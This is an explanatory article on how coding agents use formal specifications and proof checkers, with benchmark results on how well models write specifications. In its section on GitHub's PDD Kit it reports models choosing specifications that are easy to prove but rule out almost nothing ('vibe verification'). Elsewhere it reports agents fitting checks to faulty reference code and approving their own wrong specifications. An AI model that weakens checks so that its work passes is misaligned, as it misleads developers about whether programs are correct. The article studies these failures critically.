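A checker can verify a program against a formal specification but not against an English description. This helps only when an agent has trouble getting the program right without the checker. Most SWE-Proof fixes are short, and with a supplied specification, the typical Nagini run called the verifier once and the program was accepted. When Opus had the edit location but had to write the specification itself, it called Velvet about nine times per issue and Lean about twice, because Lean's messages showed exactly what was left to prove. The final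 pass rates were still similar, at 91.8% with Velvet and 89.6% with Lean.

For the data stores, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues' system almost always failed without the checker's detailed feedback. Neither a longer description nor a few tests would show an agent which order of messages it has overlooked.

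## Who writes the specification

An expert had to write the formal specifications before any agent could start on the data stores. Agarwal and colleagues report that writing the six took a few days, probably less than a day each. People spent many months writing Chapar's proof, so if agents can write both the program and the proof, people have much less work to do.

A team starting from nothing should expect to spend longer, because the expert already knew the field and could start from Chapar's published specification. The six specifications also have a lot in common, and the one that combines read-your-writes with monotonic writes needed no text of its own, because a store only has to satisfy both. The printed versions still let a replica return a blank starting value when it shouldn't, and finding gaps like that takes more time. Agarwal and colleagues call writing the specification the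 largest open problem.

### Twice as long as the program

The table compares the length of each specification with the program and proof that IDS wrote for it.

| Property | Specification (lines) | Program (lines) | Proof (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 159 | 76 | 546 |
| Monotonic writes | 158 | 95 | 627 |
| Monotonic reads | 185 | 102 | 961 |
| Causal consistency | 248 | 126 | 3,681 |
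| Labelled causal consistency | 268 | 126 | 3,798 |

The specifications are 1.7 to 2.1 times as long as the programs. Each includes text common to all of them, such as the types of the seven functions and the rules for how messages travel, so the text specific to one property is shorter than the lengths in the table.

The specifications are long because each is itself a complete store. The expert wrote a wasteful 159-line program to get a 76-line one from an agent. Someone who only wanted a program could have written the 76 lines directly. The extra work makes sense for someone who also wants the proof, which is far longer than either program and which no person had to write.

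### Is a detailed specification just code?

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez disputes that writing a specification instead of code saves work. In the blog post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to become code, or something very like it, so writing it takes as much precision as writing the program.

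The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification and invited readers to have an agent build Symphony from it in any programming language. Much of the document is effectively code. It lists database fields, gives the retry delay as an exact formula, and in places contains pseudocode.

Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build it in Haskell. The program had several bugs, and even after Claude fixed them, it made no progress on a request to create an empty code repository. The specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation, and adding enough detail to prevent such failures would have made it even more like the program itself. Even a detailed specification may not be enough. The data format YAML has a very detailed specification and a set of conformance tests, but most YAML software still doesn't follow the specification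 fully.

This was one attempt in one fairly uncommon language. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports more success with much less text. A language model wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent, and Claude Code built a working agent from it. That agent then built another from the same specification. A simple coding agent is a familiar program by now, so the model could probably fill in most of what the text left out. Symphony, though, has more details that nobody could guess.

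The data stores seem to support Gonzalez's argument even better than Symphony does, because their specifications are actual code and are longer than the programs. But there are good reasons to write a second, longer version of a program.

A specification can be simple because it doesn't have to be fast. The usual definition of the Fibonacci numbers makes each one the sum of the two before it. A program that follows this definition literally repeats the same sums an enormous number of times, while a fast program keeps track of the last two numbers. People can easily check the definition and rely on a proof that the fast program agrees with it. Panchekha, a computer scientist who also uses this example, adds that most programs have many specifications at different levels rather than a single one for the whole program.

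People can also check a specification once and use it for many programs. Agarwal and colleagues used each data-store specification for at least 27 runs, and nobody had to work out again what read-your-writes means. If the team later wants a faster store, it can keep the specification and let an agent replace everything else. If people had checked the 76-line program by reading it instead, they would have to check it again whenever someone changed it.

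The third reason is that a proof checker can compare a program with a formal specification. Symphony's document is in English, so Gonzalez had to run the program to find out that it didn't work.

None of this shows that writing a specification saves effort. Gonzalez writes that "specifications were never meant to be time-saving devices." For a small program that can safely fail now and then, writing a formal specification is more work than writing the code. Gonzalez also warns that a company in a hurry will produce careless specifications, and thinks parts of Symphony's specification read as if an AI wrote them.

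### How well agents write formal specifications

If an agent could write the formal specification from an English description, it would save most of the expert's few days of work. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the data stores, tested this in *Verus-SpecGym* on 581 programming-contest problems. For each problem, an agent had to write two conditions for Verus, the verifier for Rust programs. One describes the valid inputs, and the other describes the correct outputs for a given input.

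Their simplest illustration is a search task. Given a sorted list and a number, the program must return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if it doesn't occur. A specification can go wrong in four ways:

- It rejects a valid input, for example by requiring every number to be larger than the one before. That rules out [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].
- It accepts an invalid input, such as the unsorted list [3, 2, 3].
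- It rejects a right output, for example because it doesn't allow −1.
- It accepts a wrong output, for example position 3 for the number 20 in the first list, where the answer is 1.

The last kind is the most dangerous, because a verifier could then approve a wrong program. It's also hard to test for, since ordinary test suites contain only valid inputs and right answers. The researchers found invalid inputs and wrong answers on Codeforces, which hosts the contests. After a program passes the official tests there, other contestants may try to break it with their own input, in what the site calls a "hack". A good specification should reject any input that Codeforces rejects as invalid. If the input is valid and the program gives a wrong answer, the specification should reject that answer.

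Each problem had an average of 234 tests, and a specification had to pass all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%. Without the tests that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, so about a quarter of its specifications that passed the other tests accepted at least one case they should have rejected.

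GPT-5.3-Codex could often write a correct program for a problem it had specified incorrectly. Of the 187 problems where its specification was wrong and each input has only one right answer, it solved 153 in Python. A developer who asks the same agent for a program and then a specification could therefore end up checking a correct program against a wrong specification.

Some failures had causes other than misunderstanding. The weaker models often wrote specifications that didn't compile, and even good models had to stay within the part of Verus that the researchers could run as tests. But 234 tests can't catch every error, so some of the specifications that passed are probably wrong.

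Asking a model to review the specifications helps only partly. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that compiled but failed at least one test, it approved 49 (26%). A different model might have been stricter.

These models are no longer the newest, and later results come from other tasks. *AuXSpec* reports on a small model with four billion parameters, trained specifically to write specifications. On VERINA's Lean tasks, its first attempt at a specification was right 54.2% of the time, or 73.8% when it could also see test cases. Before training, it scored zero. Its first attempt at the code was right 77.2% of the time without test cases, so it too got programs right more often than specifications.

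Short statements are easier to translate. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), the Monty system translated 89.7% of single English assertions correctly with its better model. It did worse when the English described a deliberately wrong assertion, because the models tended to write a sensible one instead. The same tendency could produce a wrong specification for a user with an unusual requirement.

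### Checks that copy the code

Agents have a further problem when a program already exists. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents one English requirement at a time, along with the repository it came from and a reference program. The agents had to write checks in ordinary code, plus scenarios to run them on. The researchers told them to treat the English as the standard but didn't say whether the reference program was correct.

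The 291 tasks come from 13 real projects. For each task, the researchers made a program that breaks the requirement but passes the project's own tests. They also collected correct programs that differ from the reference in ways the requirement doesn't mention. A faithful set of checks must reject the faulty program and accept all the correct ones.

No agent managed this on more than 63% of the tasks. The agents caught the faulty program 11 to 22 percentage points more often than that, but many of their checks also rejected correct programs. For example, if the English description requires only that a function report an error when a file is missing, an agent that looks at the code might also require the exact wording of the message. A developer who later improved the wording would then get a false alarm.

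When the researchers showed the agents a faulty program as the reference, every agent's score fell by another 19 to 31 points. The agents' checks accepted the fault or rejected the correct version. These checks aren't mathematical specifications, but *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* found that models fit those to faulty code too.

The same study also compared formal specifications with step-by-step reasoning about the program in English. Across 1,403 contest programs, the English method was better for determining whether a program met its requirement. A formal proof is far stronger evidence than an English argument when the specification is right, but here the model wrote the specification while it could see a program that might be faulty.

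So an agent should probably write the specification before it sees any code, or leave it to a separate agent. The same separation can help with review. In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one model translates the formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model decides whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. A translator that had seen the requirement might repeat it and hide a mistake in the specification.

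### Questions, exploration and review

Most proposals for everyday software divide the work between a person and an agent. In one common arrangement, the agent asks questions until it knows enough to write the specification, much as TiCoder does with test cases. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes an agent for operating systems that works this way. The agent reads the relevant code, then "grills" the developer about anything still undecided. After each answer it goes back to the code, since one decision often raises another. Once the agent and developer agree, the agent writes the specification and checks it for omissions and contradictions before another agent starts on the program.

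*Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tests a limited version of this on the VERINA tasks. An agent asks at most three or ten questions, writes a clearer English description, and then passes it to a model that writes Lean. The answers come from a reference solution, so the agent is in effect questioning a user who always knows exactly what the program should do. The paper acknowledges that the results may not carry over to real developers, who sometimes won't have an answer.

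An agent can sometimes work out the specification by experiment. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks where an agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program from scratch, using its documentation and a copy that it can run but not open. In the usual approach, one agent alternates between trying out the program and writing its own version. In SpecFirst, one agent only explores the program. It tries empty inputs, provokes error messages and combines options, then writes up what it found under six headings, such as "Error patterns" and "Edge cases". A second agent then writes the code from that document.

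This might help because it gives the model a written list to return to. One of the programs, gomplate, fills in text templates. Working on it without SpecFirst, GPT-5.5 listed all the tool's groups of functions early on but never mentioned six of them again. Its version left out all six and failed 126 tests as a result.

SpecFirst improved the share of tests passed by 6.9% to 21.3% across four models and 200 programs. Some of that gain may come from extra computing, since SpecFirst adds an agent to the process. Its specification is also in plain English, and there is no proof. SpecFirst's first agent can query a working program that already behaves correctly. Opus had no such program in SWE-Proof, where it gained nothing from writing its own specifications, and someone who wants a new program won't have one either.

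GitHub takes another approach in GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype from November 2026 that it built with Microsoft Research. People stop reviewing code line by line and review a statement of what the code should do. It works roughly like this:

1. A team member states a requirement in ordinary language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens."
2. An agent reads the existing code and asks questions about the requirement. It records the answers in a document called an intent artifact.
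3. Two reviewers have to approve the document.
4. The agent turns whatever it can into a Verus specification. The rest becomes informal requirements, which it checks with tests.
5. A coding agent writes the program, and Verus checks the proof. If the specification turns out to contradict itself, the question goes back to the team.

The final report states which results rest on a proof and which on tests. GitHub warns that in the simpler alternative, where a model writes its own specification, the model tends to choose statements that are easy to prove and rule out almost nothing. GitHub calls this "vibe verification".

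PDD Kit reduces that risk by having people approve the requirements first. But GitHub also promises that users need no background in formal methods, and users without one can't check step 4 themselves. Verus enforces a translation of the English they approved, and translation is where the models in Verus-SpecGym went wrong. PDD Kit also has a language model look for gaps and runs tests, which should catch some of the errors, but GitHub hasn't published measurements of how many get through. Its diagram of the reviewing time saved has a note saying the proportions are only illustrative.

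It's also unclear how carefully people will review text that an agent has drafted. GitHub's *Spec Kit* already offers a plain-language version of the idea. Each project goes from specification to plan to tasks to code, and the agent drafts the specification for the developer to review. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) looked at student projects that followed this general method. In six of them, an agent had committed every specification. Only 39% of the lines added to the repositories came from changes that referenced an existing specification, and 14% of the specifications arrived in the same commit as the code they described. These developers were students, but professionals under deadline pressure may not do much better.

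### When plain language is the better choice

A formal specification is most useful when the requirement stays the same for years. Read-your-writes, for example, has meant roughly the same thing since 1994. Other teams are still working out what their product should do, which Krentsel and colleagues compare to signing a contract that can't cover every situation in advance. They recommend a second loop around the usual cycle of writing and checking code, in which people watch how the program behaves in real use. When people dislike something that passed every check, they revise the requirements and the agent starts again.

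Each pass through that loop takes more work with a formal specification. An agent may be able to redo the program and the proof within hours, but someone who understands the formal text has to change it correctly, which takes much longer than changing a sentence of English.

Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* that specifications don't force a team to settle everything at the start. The point, in Brooker's view, is to make decisions at a higher level than code, where the team can keep revising them. This works well for the mostly English documents Brooker has in mind. When proofs are involved, how well this works depends on how much of the old proof still holds after each change.

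Some requirements are also hard to state formally. PDD Kit leaves user interfaces and outside cryptography libraries to tests. The set of such requirements can shrink, though. Panchekha has worked on formal specifications for web page layout, which most people would have thought hard to formalize.

Programmers have always worked without complete specifications, too. Imperial College London points out that they build on other people's libraries after reading a short introduction and a few function signatures, and almost never read the libraries' code. An agent guessing from a one-paragraph description does something similar, although a popular library, unlike the agent's new code, has thousands of other users who would notice a serious fault.

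Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) puts the lowest total cost for most work somewhere between a paragraph and a full specification, with some structure, some examples and enough automatic checks that reviewers don't have to guess. This judgment is based on experience, without measurements.

Lahiri describes the same range in more detail. A single test, such as the correct output for one list, takes the least effort to write, followed by assertions and then full specifications for a verifier. A team can start with the few points where an agent is most likely to misread the request and add more where a failure would be serious. Even without a full specification, assertions that language models wrote from English descriptions caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects.
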